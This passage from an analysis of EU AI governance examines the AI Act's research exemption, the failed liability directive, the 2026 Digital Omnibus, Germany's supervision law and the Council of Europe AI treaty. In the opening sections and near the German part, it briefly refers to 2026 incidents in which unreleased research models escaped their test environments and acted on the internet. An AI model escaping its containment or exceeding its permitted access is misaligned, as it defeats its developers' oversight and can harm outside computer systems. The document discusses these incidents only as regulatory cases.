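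The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker one for reading the existing rule that way. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. That exception was written for companies that deliberately test a system outside the laboratory. An agent loose on the internet is certainly in real-world conditions, but these companies had meant to keep their models inside.

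The Commission could instead rely on the company's duties for models it has already released. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' development, sale or use. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be strongest if a model involved in an incident was already on the market or was a version of one that was, and weakest if it was a new model that the company never meant to release.

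Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own report, an unreleased research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company only uses itself. The preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that has an unreleased model write the code for its products might not qualify for this exclusion.

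*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written before the incidents, sets out four ways of reading Article 2 to cover models in internal use and tests them against the research exemptions. Even if one of these readings is right, it would not settle the present cases, because a company testing a model is not yet using it for ordinary work.

The dispute also affects what the AI Office learns. OpenAI informed it of the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would again depend on companies to volunteer the information, for the models that outsiders know least about.

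### Who would have to agree to change the exemption

Removing the exemption would require amending the Act through another round of co-decision. The European Parliament and the Council had just finished one with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which dates from 8 July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed its incident.

If the Commission proposed such a change, some governments would probably resist it, as Scharpf expected of rules on production, because a rule for testing would apply to work done inside Europe's own laboratories, whereas a rule for released models falls mostly on American companies. But governments also have a reason to want a common rule on testing that they did not have for factory conditions, since an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere.

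The Commission can avoid that negotiation for now by adopting a broad reading and waiting for a company to challenge it. The Court of Justice would then decide what the exemption covers, and its ruling would become the new default. A ruling for the Commission would be harder to undo than one against it. If the Court accepted the broad reading, governments that disliked it would need a new law to reverse it, which the Commission could decline to propose. If the Court rejected it, the Commission could propose an amendment, but 13 governments could block it.

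A narrow reading would also strengthen the case that national governments may regulate testing themselves. A country with frontier laboratories could then act alone, and everyone else would depend on its decision. National laws against hacking apply in any case, though they were written for human intruders and usually require intent.

### The price of delegation

No directly elected official decides whether a model is safe enough for the European market. The Parliament can question the Commission, or dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot overrule a decision about one company. The public may also struggle to judge how well the AI Office works, because much of the evidence consists of business secrets.

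Giving governments a vote on each case would make decisions more accountable to national politics, but it would bring back the problem that delegation solved. France would vote on Mistral, and governments that did not want to offend Washington could abstain. If a fine needed a qualified majority in favour, those abstentions would help the company avoid it.

Governments still influence enforcement through the budget. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40, most with technical backgrounds. These staff have to supervise more than thirty companies, some of which employ thousands of people. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but the Parliament and the Council decide on the EU's budget together. Governments cannot veto an investigation, but through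 the Council they can leave the AI Office with too few people to run it.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, concluded that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI and other groups also urged the Commission to use its powers early, and Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The AI Office has chosen a softer approach so far, and an official told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Dialogue can help a small office that depends on companies to explain systems they understand far better. But companies could also use long discussions to wear the regulator down, as officials in North Rhine-Westphalia did to the builders of the Kalkar reactor.

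Foreign governments can also apply pressure. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in the summer of 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so it has to weigh a fine for an American AI company against tariffs on European cars. An independent agency would be less exposed to that conflict. In this case, the Commission may face less pressure because American authorities are also interested. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October, according to Axios.

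The Commission's handling of maize 1507 shows that a body with the power to decide alone may still hesitate to use it. If the Commission hesitated over a frontier model, the company would benefit because its model would stay on the market in the meantime.

Finally, the AI Office must use powers that others wrote for a different problem. It can refine the code of practice as it learns from incidents, and the Commission can change the computing threshold. But the Office's strongest sanction is to take a model off the European market, which would not stop a company in California from testing an unreleased one. A fine would affect such a company if the Court agrees that the Act applies to the test.

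## The failed AI liability directive and the 2026 changes to the AI Act

Between 2022 and 2026 the EU's institutions considered two AI bills under the same co-decision rule. The Commission withdrew the first, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, after three years and before the Parliament or the Council had voted. The second amended the AI Act and became law in about eight months. National law would continue to apply if the liability bill failed, but strict new duties would start on 2 August 2026 if the amendments failed.

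### A liability bill that never reached a vote

People who claim compensation usually have to prove that someone was at fault, that they suffered damage and that the fault caused it. The last is especially hard when the cause lies inside an AI system whose workings the company keeps secret. The Commission's proposal of September 2022 would have shifted part of this burden of proof, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains.

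If a developer had carelessly trained a lending system on faulty data and the system had refused someone a loan, the bill would still have required the applicant to prove the carelessness and the loss. The developer would then have had to show that its carelessness did not cause the refusal. If the claim was plausible, a court could also have ordered the developer to hand over technical documents, even before the applicant sued. But the bill might not have covered a case in which a bank employee made the final decision on the system's advice, and it left each country to define fault for itself.

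The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the bill, records that members suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act. In January 2025 Axel Voss, the German member in charge, set out a timetable for adopting the bill by February 2026, and a public consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Eight days later the Commission listed the bill for withdrawal, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). The Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement", the same reason it gave for dropping its reform of votes on GM crops. It formally withdrew the bill in October.

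Governments never voted to block the bill. Their officials had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which held the Council presidency, was interested in continuing. Members of the Parliament disagreed about whether the EU needed the law, and in May 2025 the internal-market committee called it premature and unnecessary. The Commission was therefore predicting a deadlock when it withdrew the bill. The prediction may have been right, but the withdrawal meant that no government had to vote against making it easier for victims to get compensation.

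American pressure may have contributed to the directive's withdrawal. Vice-President JD Vance had criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. A Verfassungsblog post accepted that this might have influenced the Commission but described the bill's prospects as already poor.

Claimants can still use national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and requires no proof of fault. But the directive compensates only for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so it would not help the loan applicant. The bill's withdrawal took away nothing that governments already had, and it hurt companies less than victims because companies would have had to deal with 27 national laws on fault even if the bill had passed.

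### The proposal to postpone the high-risk rules

The amendments to the AI Act mostly concerned high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. Stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education or border control had to meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight from 2 August 2026. AI with a safety function in a product, such as a lift or a toy, had until August 2027.

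Companies would normally show that they comply with the rules by following technical standards. But the standards were late, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules, as the European Union acknowledged in the preamble to the amending law.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Under it, duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised companies to keep preparing for August 2026, because nobody knew when the standards would be ready or whether the amendments would pass. The Commission also wanted to relax some duties. For example, companies that considered their systems exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to enter them in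 an EU database.

Governments were more cautious than the Commission. By 11 February they had produced 226 pages of comments and amendments, which moved increasingly far from the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The Council settled its position on 13 March. The Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. They now agreed on when the duties should begin, but not on which products the duties should cover.

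### Industrial AI and the breakdown of talks

The dispute concerned two lists of product safety laws in an annex to the Act. Products covered by Section A, such as toys, medical devices and machinery, had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own safety laws. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, such as aircraft. Instead, the Commission writes similar requirements into those products' own rules. The Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws in Section A to Section B.

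German industry pressed hard for this change. VDMA, the machinery makers' association, wanted at least the Machinery Regulation moved, and Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". On 19 April Chancellor Friedrich Merz told an industrial fair in Hanover that he would try to exempt industrial AI where possible, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026).

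Merz's coalition partner, the SPD, urged German members of the Parliament to oppose changes that would weaken the Act, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. Merz also faced opposition in the Council. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, had asked the EU to clarify how the Act overlapped with machinery law. But on 23 April Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI.

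Some of the Parliament's own negotiators also had doubts. Michael McNamara warned that moving AI rules into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", and Brando Benifei said it would split a common framework into twelve. More than 40 civil society organisations objected to the proposed changes. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European work on AI standards, feared that structural changes would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work. The move might therefore have delayed the standards further.

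Talks on 28 April broke down after twelve hours. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, blamed "a German EPP coup together with the far right" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). The EPP is the Parliament's largest group and includes Merz's party. Arba Kokalari, the EPP's negotiator, blamed the Council for not being serious about cutting bureaucracy. Van Sparrentak was speaking as an opponent, but Germany's demand did have much more support in the Parliament than among the other governments.

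### What was traded in May

The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) warned that the original August date would stand unless the negotiators agreed by June. They met again and reached a deal early on 7 May.

The Council accepted the transfer of machinery, Germany's key demand, and the Parliament gave up on transferring the other eleven laws. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* quotes Kokalari as denying that the transfer was a favour to Germany alone, since many European companies had complained. The negotiators also restored the duty to register systems that companies consider exempt and the rule that companies may use sensitive personal data to correct bias only where strictly necessary.

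Machinery will still face some AI rules. By August 2028 the Commission must add requirements that reflect those in the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, the successor to the 1989 directive. For the other products, it may use delegated acts to limit a requirement of the AI Act where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. Makers of medical devices got no exemption, although the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that small firms would have to comply with overlapping laws.

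The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, many more than in March. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), 135 of the abstentions came from the three groups to the right of the EPP. Those groups may have been disappointed by the narrow exemption, though the vote record does not include their reasons. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that Germany had hoped for more but decided to approve the deal. The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The EU published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

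| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Act's requirements apply directly | Similar requirements in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| AI-made sexual images without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
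| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must take measures to ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take measures to support its development |

The postponement will have effects beyond 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The company may keep selling new units of the same model. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems qualify for this exception. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The law also narrowed the meaning of a "safety component", so AI that only assists a user or improves a product's performance does not make the product high-risk.

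The same law strengthened the AI Office. For AI systems that it alone supervises, the Office may now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It needs a national court's permission where national law requires it. The Office can also make a company's promises legally binding. If a company ignores an order, the Office can impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

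These powers apply to products such as a developer's own chatbot. The law did not change the duties of frontier model developers under Article 55 or postpone their enforcement.

### How much the default explains

| | Liability directive | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 28 September 2022 | 19 November 2025 |
| Decision rule | Co-decision | Co-decision |
| Main purpose | Help victims obtain compensation | Give companies more time and simpler rules |
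| If the bill failed | National liability law continued | Stand-alone high-risk systems faced full duties on 2 August 2026 |
| Outcome | The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 | In force on 27 July 2026 |

The timing of the Omnibus is good evidence that the default mattered. Negotiators failed to agree after twelve hours of talks in April, then settled nine days later. The Council said the institutions had given this part of the package "utmost priority" because of the August date, in an announcement republished by the EU's diplomatic service as *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026).

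A companion bill on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules had no such deadline, and in May 2026 it was still in the Council. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* shows that industry groups feared governments were weakening it there. The bill may also have been slower because it dealt with different and perhaps more divisive subjects.

The default also explains why both sides had room to agree. Suppose that the duties due in August had a strictness of 8 on the scale used earlier, and that most governments wanted 6 while the Parliament's majority wanted 3. The governments would accept anything from 4 to 8, and the Parliament anything up to 8. Both would therefore prefer any rule between 4 and 8 to no agreement, so the default cannot explain why they settled on a deal in which machinery left the Act and medical devices stayed.

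In the liability case, by contrast, a government that liked its own law could end up worse off under a common one, and waiting did it no harm. No deadline forced the Parliament or the Council to decide, and the people with the most to gain were future victims, who did not yet know they would need the law.

The machinery makers are a difficult case for this explanation. Before the May deal, VDMA wrote that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution. If so, one of the groups that most wanted change was not afraid of the talks failing. Its members had less reason to hurry, because the duties for products were not due until August 2027. VDMA may also have been bluffing, since a group that seems willing to accept failure can demand more. Either way, it got its main demand, which fits Scharpf's view that those who would lose least if the talks failed have the bargaining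 power.

Industry pressure could explain both outcomes without the default, but it cannot explain why companies failed to get the other eleven product laws moved, or why the registration duty came back. Companies had obvious reasons to welcome the postponement and little reason to want a law that would have made them easier to sue. In April 2026 a broad group of industry associations called for a swift agreement on the Omnibus, in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Pressure is also the best explanation for the special treatment of machinery, which a chancellor and several large companies backed.

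The effect of the missing standards is harder to separate from that of the default. A duty to make a system accurate and secure is much more expensive to meet when nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy or security. The delay in the standards made the August deadline more alarming, even to governments that supported the Act. It also gave everyone a practical reason to postpone the rules without calling them a mistake. If the standards had been ready, the same deadline would probably have put less pressure on the negotiators.

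The two bills also differed in content, and it is easier to agree on a new date than on how courts in 27 countries should handle claims. European governments have long struggled to agree on common compensation rules. They did, however, agree on the revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed alongside the failed bill. If that revision had failed, an older directive would have continued to apply and no strict duties would have taken effect. Governments can therefore agree, even on liability, without the threat of a worse outcome if they fail. The revision updated an existing European law on products, while the failed bill would have affected national rules on fault.

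The default outcome without an agreement therefore explains the speed of the Omnibus better than its content. It probably contributed to the failure of the liability bill, but its effect there is harder to isolate because the two bills covered different subjects and there are no recorded government votes.

### Whether the AI Act is locked in

Shortly before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the economist and former member of the European Parliament Luis Garicano argued in Silicon Continent that the EU would be unable to correct the AI Act. He thinks the Act will keep useful products out of Europe. One example is a program that identifies what each child does not understand and adapts the lesson. The Act treats the program as high-risk because it evaluates pupils, and therefore requires detailed checks. The Act also bans inferring pupils' emotions, so the program could not respond to their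 frustration. An American entrepreneur building such a program told Garicano that he would not enter the European market.

Garicano blames the EU's incentives for its failure to correct its laws. The EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' national income, so officials and politicians make their careers by passing laws instead of spending money. Those who negotiated a law in detail would have to admit a mistake to dismantle it, and governments lack the unity to demand fundamental change. Garicano expected the simplification bills to extend deadlines and reduce paperwork but leave the substance of the laws unchanged.

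The evidence that the Act stifles innovation is weaker than the account of why it is hard to change. Garicano points out that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, but the Act's duties for model developers had not yet taken effect. Some investors may have stayed away in anticipation, but Europe's lag in AI began before the Act. The teaching program would also be legal if the company removed its emotion detection and met the requirements. It is hard to know whether those requirements cost more than they are worth until someone has had to apply them.

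The opposing argument is that requiring joint consent protects safety rules from attempts to weaken them. Companies have a clear financial interest in weaker rules, while the people the rules protect are scattered and often don't know the rules exist. Co-decision means that a few large firms seeking to change the Act must persuade two institutions, elected in different ways, when they might need to persuade only one if a single majority could rewrite it. On this view, the institutions should strip out much of any proposal to weaken the Act before it becomes law.

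Garicano was too pessimistic about whether the EU could change the Act. The Commission proposed relaxing its own law, and the institutions exempted a whole class of products from most of it before the high-risk duties took effect. But Garicano's prediction about the substance was mostly right. The teaching program remains high-risk, although its maker now has until December 2027 to comply. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser in the Parliament, called the changes "minor steps" that would not solve the structural problems, according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

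The outcome for the product laws supports the argument that safety rules are better protected when both the Parliament and the Council must agree to change them. The Parliament's majority wanted to move twelve laws, but only one was moved. Co-decision did not prevent the postponement, because majorities in both institutions wanted it. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the deal rolled back protections and left room for the Commission to weaken others later. Co-decision protects a rule only while enough members of at least one institution want to keep it. The Parliament defended binding duties for AI models against the three largest governments in 2023, but by 2026 most governments were defending the high-risk rules against the Parliament.

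The need for consent makes rules hard to strengthen as well as to weaken, and for frontier AI the difficulty of strengthening them may matter more. The main example of tightening in 2026 is the ban on AI-made sexual images, which the institutions added after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced such images in late 2025. They agreed on it within about half a year, which suggests that a scandal can lead to a stricter Act quite quickly. But the ban had wide support and could be attached to a bill that already had a deadline. A licensing requirement for frontier models, or a rule that they be tested before release, would face much stronger objections, and no deadline currently forces the institutions to decide on either.

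## Germany's dispute over who supervises AI

Under the AI Act, member states must supervise most AI systems themselves, and they had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible. Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. When the federal government proposed a law, the Länder asked it to take over work that the bill assigned to them, which is the opposite of what Scharpf's theory would suggest. The federal government refused.

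Only the Commission supervises frontier models. The German authorities in this dispute deal with AI systems, including products that companies build on those models.

The delay arose at the federal level, not with the Länder. The previous federal coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and its successor took office only three months before the deadline. The new government's bill did not reach the Bundestag until March 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records a complaint from the Greens, who had called on the government the previous October to act.

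### How the law divides supervision

The law is known as the KI-MIG. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates electricity, telecommunications and railways, responsible for every AI system unless the law names another authority. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) contains a long list of exceptions.

| AI system | Who supervises it |
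|---|---|
| A company's program for screening job applicants | Federal Network Agency |
| A bank's program for assessing borrowers | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| AI with a safety function in a medical device, lift or toy | The existing authority for that product, usually a Land authority |
| A program used by a Land's police or by a town council | An authority chosen by that Land |
| A high-risk program used by the federal police | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
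| AI used by a private broadcaster for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen by the Land |
| A model developer's own chatbot | The EU's AI Office |

The same program can therefore come under different authorities depending on who uses it. A bank that uses AI to choose its staff is supervised in this by the Federal Network Agency, not BaFin. If a Land ministry uses the same program, an authority of that Land supervises it.

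The Agency also takes complaints about any AI system and passes them to the right authority. A new centre within the Agency helps other authorities with difficult cases and encourages them to interpret the Act the same way, but it cannot overrule a Land authority.

The independent chamber consists of the Agency's president and vice-presidents. In the Bundestag, the Left party doubted that the people who run the Agency could also be independent of it. The Bundesrat had already asked the federal government to check whether the chamber complied with EU law, and the government answered that it did.

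Federal tax offices have unusual protection. If the Agency thinks one is breaking the AI Act, it may act only with the agreement of the federal finance ministry. If the two cannot agree by the Agency's deadline, the case passes to the ministry. The ministry can therefore take over a case against its own tax offices by withholding agreement. The joint decision is made within a single level of government, and the default when the two disagree favours the side under investigation.

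### What the Länder asked for

The Bundesrat adopted its opinion on the bill on 27 March 2026. *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) contains the opinion and the federal government's reply. The Bundesrat decides by majority, so some Länder may not have supported every request.

The Länder wanted the Federal Network Agency to also supervise AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The AI Act normally leaves this to the authority that already checks the product, but it lets a member state choose another. The Länder also asked the government to consider having the Agency enforce all of the Act's bans on particular uses of AI.

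For AI used by the Länder's own public bodies, the opinion proposed an optional transfer of supervision instead of a general one. One or more Länder could sign a state treaty with the federal government and hand supervision to the Agency or another federal authority. A Land that preferred to supervise its own bodies would not have to join, so no Land could have stopped the others. The opinion also said that a new "joint task" in the Basic Law, like those created in 1969, was conceivable and would make sense.

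On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the premiers of the Länder had agreed on a plan for modernising the state. It included a political commitment to pool work of this kind and named the AI Act as a suitable subject. The Bundesrat complained that the bill contradicted this plan.

Cost was one reason for the request. The federal government estimated that the law would cost the Länder and their municipalities €33.1 million a year, or about €2 million per Land. It put their one-off costs at only €28,000. The Bundesrat replied that this figure was unrealistic, because the Länder would have to hire staff and adapt their computer systems. They had not had time to estimate the costs reliably, and the task of supervising their own public bodies had first appeared in the final bill. The government stood by its figures, which it had extrapolated from a survey of Länder that carry out 76.5 per cent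 of all market surveillance done by the Länder.

Another reason was the shortage of specialists. If every Land built its own team, sixteen governments would compete with the federal government and one another for the same few people. The Länder also expected their authorities to interpret the Act differently. They gave the example of tax software, which one Land often writes for all sixteen, so up to sixteen authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the tax office that wrote the software should decide for all the Länder. The federal government promised to consider this proposal and the one for state treaties, but the final law contains neither.

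### Why the federal government refused

For AI in products, the government gave mainly practical reasons. It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it. In a pump that gives a patient medicine, for example, the danger of a software error depends on whether the pump itself limits the dose. An authority that already knows such pumps is well placed to judge this, and the manufacturer deals with only one authority. The government added that many companies had asked for this arrangement. The Bundesrat thought the arrangement would duplicate work at federal and Land level.

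The government's constitutional objections mostly concerned the Länder's own public bodies. It had "considerable" doubts about letting a federal authority supervise AI in a Land's administration. It did not explain these doubts in detail, but the obvious difficulty is that a federal agency could order a Land's police force to stop using a program, although policing is mainly a matter for the Länder.

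These doubts also led the government to reject the Länder's request for an extra year before they had to supervise their own bodies. The Agency would have supervised those bodies in the meantime, because it is responsible wherever the law names nobody else. The government considered this constitutionally doubtful even for a year.

It also relied on the ban on "mixed administration", under which federal and Land authorities must normally carry out their own tasks and make their own decisions. The Constitutional Court applied this principle in 2007 when it ruled against job centres run jointly by federal and local authorities, partly because citizens should be able to tell who is responsible for a decision. The government concluded that the Agency's new centre could advise a Land authority but not decide a case for it.

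The federal government saw no reason to reimburse the Länder for work that it had left with them, citing three articles of the Basic Law. Under Article 83, the Länder normally carry out federal laws as their own responsibility, and the government applied the same principle to EU regulations. Article 104a requires each level of government to pay for its own tasks, and Article 109 keeps their budgets separate.

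Despite these arguments, the government could probably have centralised much of the supervision of AI in products, but it preferred to use the existing authorities in the Länder. In its own reply, it accepted that a federal law can name federal authorities for parts of the work. Article 87(3) of the Basic Law allows the federal government to set up central agencies for subjects on which it may legislate, and a Bundesrat committee later pointed to this article as a possible solution.

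Its case is stronger for Land public bodies. Even a state treaty might not have solved the problem, because the Constitutional Court has held that the two levels of government cannot change the division of powers by agreement. Amending the Basic Law to create a new joint task would be safer, but that would need two thirds of the Bundestag, where the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD has only a narrow majority.

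### The vote on 10 July

The Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June 2026 with modest changes. The bill set up a committee where federal and Land authorities can discuss actual cases, but its conclusions do not bind them. It also required the government to review the arrangement within 18 months and again within three years. In the lead committee, the coalition parties had voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens had voted against it, and the Left had abstained. The AfD repeated the Länder's complaints about duplication and said the law divided responsibility among six federal and sixteen Land authorities.

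On the same day, the Bundestag adopted a resolution calling for effective and uniform market surveillance (Bundesrat, *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages*, 2026). The Bundestag wanted to keep pursuing a "one-stop shop" within the federal order, but its only instruction to the government was to check regularly how well the Agency advises companies and others.

The changes did not satisfy the Bundesrat's committee for digital affairs. In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) of 26 June, the digital affairs committee recommended convening the mediation committee, which settles disputes between the two chambers. The digital affairs committee wanted a fundamental revision and repeated the concerns about cost, scarce specialists and conflicting decisions.

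The recommendation failed in the full Bundesrat on 10 July. It needed 35 of the chamber's 69 votes, so abstentions counted against it. The Bundesrat does not normally record how each Land votes, but many Länder publish their own positions. Hesse and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern opposed mediation (Hessische Landesvertretung, *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Hessen und Ergebnisliste*, 2026; Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 2026). Saxony, Bremen and Lower Saxony abstained (Freistaat Sachsen, *Abstimmungsverhalten des Freistaates Sachsen und Ergebnisliste*, 2026; Freie Hansestadt Bremen, *Beschlüsse der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates*, 2026; Niedersachsen, 2026).

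These five Länder together have 21 votes. Because the recommendation failed, other Länder with at least 14 more votes must also have abstained or voted against it.

The law did not need the Bundesrat's consent. Freistaat Sachsen lists it under the article for calling the mediation committee, whereas the entries for laws that needed consent that day record the Bundesrat's approval. The published law's opening words also mention only the Bundestag's decision. Mediation would have given the Länder time and a chance to negotiate, but no veto. If mediation had failed, the coalition could normally have overridden a Bundesrat objection with its own majority. Before the 2006 reform, a law that gave Land authorities new tasks in this way would probably have needed the Bundesrat's consent.

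The Länder may have given up because their position was weak. Going without the law was also unattractive, because Germany would still have lacked a complete set of authorities for the AI Act. More of the Act's duties were due to apply on 2 August, including some on telling people when they are dealing with AI, and mediation would probably have delayed the law beyond that date. Party loyalty may also have mattered, at least in Hesse, where the CDU and SPD also govern together. The federal government published the law on 28 July, five days before the new duties began.

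### Why governments give up powers

Scharpf assumed that governments defend their own powers, budgets and administrative routines. Those interests conflicted in this case. Supervising AI gives a Land little room to make its own policy, because the EU has already written the rules, but the Land has to pay for the work and takes the blame if it misses a dangerous system. A Land that cares about its budget therefore has good reason to hand over the task.

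In the same opinion, however, the Länder asked for explicit authority to run their own "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI systems under official supervision. They argued that such projects affected their economic and innovation policy. They also wanted a Bundesrat veto over the detailed federal rules for sandboxes, and they opposed giving AI inspectors access to confidential tax data. The government rejected all three requests, although it said that Land authorities could already set up sandboxes under the bill.

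Scharpf's view of what governments want therefore fits the case fairly well, but it does not mean that they will resist every transfer of power to the centre. In the failed reform talks of 2003–04, the poorer Länder were likewise reluctant to accept new powers they might not be able to afford.

The request may also have been partly a bargaining tactic. The Länder asked the federal government to take over the work, and to pay for it if they had to do it themselves. The first demand could have been a way of strengthening the second. But the request was probably more than a tactic, because the Bundesrat drafted precise legal wording for the transfer and the premiers had endorsed pooling months earlier. Still, too few Länder cared enough about it to secure a majority for mediation.

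The outcome resembles the joint-decision trap in that the law divides supervision among many authorities, although the Bundestag called for uniform supervision and the Bundesrat for central supervision. But no Land vetoed a better arrangement. The federal government preferred to use the existing product authorities, and it thought the constitution left it little choice about who supervises Land public bodies. German reformers had seen separating the federal and Land levels as a way out of the trap, but here the separation made it harder for the two levels to pool their work, even though the Länder wanted to.

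Part of the arrangement should be easier to correct than the joint programmes of the 1970s were, because the Bundestag could probably give the Agency responsibility for AI in products by an ordinary law, without the Bundesrat's consent. The first review is due by early 2028, which may be too soon to help much, because the postponed duties for high-risk systems will barely have begun.

### What German authorities can do about frontier AI

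Suppose a German company uses an American frontier model to build a program that sorts job applications. If the program breaks the AI Act's rules, the Federal Network Agency can order the company to correct it or take it off the German market. If the fault lies in the model, the Agency cannot order the American developer to change it and has to ask the Commission to act.

The division between the Länder matters mostly for public services. One Land's authority could stop its police from using a program built on a frontier model while a neighbouring Land's authority allowed the same program. The government accepted that different assessments could create legal uncertainty and that delays in coordinating them could hamper police work. It recommended that the authorities coordinate closely, which the law encourages but cannot guarantee.

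The arrangement could also mean more competition for staff for the AI Office, which wants to hire more people. By the AfD's count, the law creates 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency alone. The AI Office, the agency and the Land authorities will all need people who understand advanced AI.

Which German authority is responsible makes little difference to the most serious risks of frontier models. Even with everything the Länder offered it, the Federal Network Agency would have had no power over the laboratories whose models escaped from their test environments in 2026.

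## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and military AI

In two areas of AI policy, a majority of European governments cannot bind the rest. An international treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and EU decisions on foreign and defence policy normally need the agreement of every member government. On Scharpf's theory, we should expect weak rules in both areas. The Council of Europe's AI treaty did become much weaker during negotiation, but many European governments cared more about wide membership than strict rules. EU governments also agreed to exclude their own military uses of AI from the AI Act.

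### A treaty negotiated with outsiders

The Council of Europe, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the EU. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and was the first binding international treaty on the subject. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

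A committee of governments wrote the treaty in ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote. Eleven other states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China, according to the official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024). *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found, based on interviews about the talks, that the United States and the European Commission dominated them.

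The United States could not veto the treaty but could refuse to join it. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the members looked for a text that it would sign. The hardest bargaining took place in a drafting group open only to potential parties. Ævarsdóttir (2024), who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, complained in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this group decided the treaty's scope at the very end, which left the full committee no time for a meaningful debate.

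The Commission negotiated for the EU under a mandate from the member governments. According to Hoxtell, it deliberately slowed the talks until it received that mandate in November 2022, because it wanted to be sure the treaty would not conflict with the unfinished AI Act. Negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023.
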